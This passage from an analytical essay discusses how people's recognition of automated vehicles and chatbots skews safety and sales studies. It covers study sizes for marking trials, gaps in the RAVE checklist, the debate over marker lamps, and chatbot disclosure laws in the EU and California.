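These mileages are based on Waymo's present crash rate being the higher of the two halves' rates. If drivers' caution around its cars already prevents crashes, the unmarked half would crash more often than the fleet does today, and detecting a 30% difference would take fewer miles, about 320 million per half. Incomplete recognition would raise the required mileage by much more. If it shrinks the 30% effect to 11%, as in the earlier example, detecting the effect would take about 1,230 crashes in the higher-rate half.

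Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers takes far less data than a trial of markings. Waymo explains that once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding more miles hardly narrows the uncertainty, which comes almost entirely from Waymo's own crashes. About 62 crashes would be enough to detect a 30% reduction against such a benchmark. A trial of markings would need about 255 in total, because both groups come from the same limited fleet.

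### Near misses in place of crashes

Near misses are common enough to study with a single car. In Maryland, 11.1% of the drivers following the unmarked car tailgated. To detect a 30% fall in that share, researchers would need about 1,200 following drivers for each version of the car. At about 45 per trip, they would need 27 trips per version, or 39 if drivers on the same trip behave slightly alike (a correlation of 0.01).

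Tailgating is only an indirect measure of injury risk. In the RAVE checklist, Scanlon and colleagues warn that minor and severe crashes have partly different causes, so a percentage drop in one does not imply the same drop in the other. Inferring a change in injuries from a change in tailgating is even less certain.

Recognition could also change how dangerous a near miss is. Someone who follows a robotaxi closely while filming it is in more danger than someone who follows an ordinary car just as closely but watches its brake lights. If markings reduced tailgating by 30% but doubled the risk from each remaining tailgater, rear-end crashes from tailgating would rise by 40%. Researchers are less likely to miss such a change if they also measure hard braking and where the following driver is looking. If tailgating falls but those measures don't improve, researchers should not treat the fall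 as a safety gain.

### What the RAVE checklist covers

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist contains 15 recommendations for studies that compare an automated fleet's past crash rate with a benchmark. Researchers should use the same definition of a crash for both groups, account for differences in where and when the groups drive, report statistical uncertainty, and present crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. They should also describe the deployment and its data sources, and state the study's limitations, if possible with the likely direction and size of each bias. Where some bias probably remains, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to test how much their assumptions affect the results, or to choose assumptions that understate the automated fleet's safety.

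None of the 15 recommendations mentions how other people react to an automated car, what markings it carries, or whether they recognize it. A study could therefore follow every recommendation without reporting whether anyone could tell that the cars were automated. The checklist's examples of factors that affect crash risk include location, road type, speed limit, time of day and weather. It also leaves near-crash measures out of scope, although Scanlon and colleagues consider them useful alongside crash rates.

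Under the general advice, a researcher could still list people's reactions as a limitation and show how the result changes under different assumptions about them. The advice to understate safety is harder to apply, because nobody knows whether reactions prevent more crashes than they cause. Taken literally, it means assuming that other drivers' caution has improved the fleet's safety record by some unmeasured amount.

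The omission matters when a reader treats the result as a measure of the software's skill or as a forecast. Lin and colleagues generalize from the checklist that more data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. By that standard, many extra miles would help less than a short statement of how recognizable the cars were, how long they had operated in the area, and whether their markings had changed.

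There is still time to add one. The International Organization for Standardization has begun work on a standard for these studies, prompted partly by the checklist.

### The debate over marking automated cars

Marketplace's *Would British drivers challenge Volvo's autonomous vehicles on purpose?* (2016) describes Volvo's plan for 100 self-driving cars in London that would look identical to its ordinary models, so few people would have recognized them. Coelingh feared that other drivers would brake hard or drive erratically to make marked cars react. Leaving every car unmarked would have made the safety record a closer measure of how the software performed among people who treated it as a human driver. It would also have prevented a comparison of marked and unmarked cars, which he found interesting.

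Others want the cars to be easy to identify. ADAC's *Marker Lights for Automated Driving*, a position paper from the German motoring club, calls for lights of a uniform color, visible from all sides, so that other road users can adapt. HERE's *Debate worth having*, a mapping company's summary of academic work, adds that labels let people give informed consent when a company tests a car around them. It also gives arguments against labels, including that they may shift responsibility onto other drivers and may change people's behavior and therefore the data. In one survey it cites, only 4% of respondents disagreed with identifying the cars. In a smaller survey of experts, nearly half were in favor and almost a third were against.

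The leading proposal is a turquoise lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued a voluntary guideline for the lamp in 2019, and the latest version is *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025). The United Nations coordinates vehicle rules for many countries, and its working group FRAV (2022) advised against making extra lights mandatory. But it recommended a common standard for countries that want to require a light showing that the automated system is on.

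According to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, a task force has presented a first draft of that standard, and Japan wants to finish it without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the lamps' color. Each country would decide whether to require the lamps, which would come on automatically where the law requires them and stay off where it prohibits them.

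GlobalAutoRegs' *Position paper on ADS marker lamps* summarizes carmakers' objections to a mandate, which include the lack of a demonstrated net safety benefit in real use and the risk that people will target the cars, attack them or rob their cargo. Someone could also fit a fake lamp to an ordinary car. The attacks in Denver and San Francisco support the concern about targeting, but those cars were easy to recognize without a lamp. A lamp would add more risk to a car that otherwise looks ordinary.

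According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Chinese survey of 4,865 people, submitted to the UN task force in November 2026, found that 83.6% favored marker lamps, though only 26.1% would accept higher car prices. In the survey, 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from an automated car, and 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down. In Maryland, only 4.8% of passing drivers moved a lane away from the marked car. The countries and markings differed, and people who agree that they would do something may not do it every time, but the gap is still a reason not to use survey answers in a crash forecast.

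Draft specifications from June 2026, also titled *ADS Marker Lamps*, require the lamp to come on automatically in fully automated mode and prohibit manual switching. This protects people who rely on the lamp, since a car that sometimes drove itself with the lamp off would mislead them. But researchers would need an exemption from a regulator to randomly switch the lamp off while software was driving, an experiment that would settle much of this debate.

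Comparing countries is a weaker substitute. If one country starts to require the lamp and a neighbor does not, researchers could compare how drivers' behavior around the same vehicle model changes in each. The result would be misleading if something else, such as a publicized crash, affected only one country at the same time.

### Disclosure laws for chatbots

Chatbot disclosure is already a legal duty in many settings. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The rule does not apply when this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorizes for use against crime.

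California's rules are narrower. A 2018 law prohibits using an online bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A 2025 law, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which provide social interaction. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and repeat the reminder at least every three hours during continued use.

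A company subject to Article 50 therefore can't repeat Luo and colleagues' sales experiment on its European customers by hiding the chatbot's identity from some of them until after they decide. The exception for obvious cases doesn't help, because people in those cases recognize the AI without a label. Comparing records from before and after August 2026 is a poor substitute, since companies also changed their models during that time.

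Companies can still vary the wording and prominence of a disclosure. Such a trial can show which wording makes more people hang up, but not how many would have stayed with no disclosure. Researchers could also tell people that a human agent is a machine, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did in one of their conditions. These laws target only machines that pass for people, but lying to real customers would raise other legal and ethical problems.

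### The case for telling people

The loss of this evidence has to be weighed against people's claim to know whether they are dealing with an AI. A person may want to know before she describes an illness, accepts advice or grows attached to a companion. The lost sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment show that the information mattered to customers. Some may have rejected a good product out of prejudice, but they were entitled to do so, and a company's wish for cleaner data does not justify taking that choice away.

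Disclosure can also make people safer, for example if they check a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor.

The argument is less clear for cars. Pedestrians don't confide in robotaxis, and a sign that distracts them from other traffic could put them in danger. Jenness and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether making automated cars easy to identify would improve safety. A city could tell residents that driverless cars operate on its streets instead of marking each car, but a pedestrian deciding whether to cross may need to know whether the car in front of them is driverless.

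Researchers can still collect some unlabeled data by recruiting volunteers who agree in advance that they may talk to either a person or a machine, and telling them afterward which it was. The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. This exemption can cover such studies, but not unlabeled trials of a commercial chatbot on the public. The volunteers will probably be more suspicious than ordinary customers, so researchers should ask them, both during the study and at the end, whether they think they are talking to a person or a machine.
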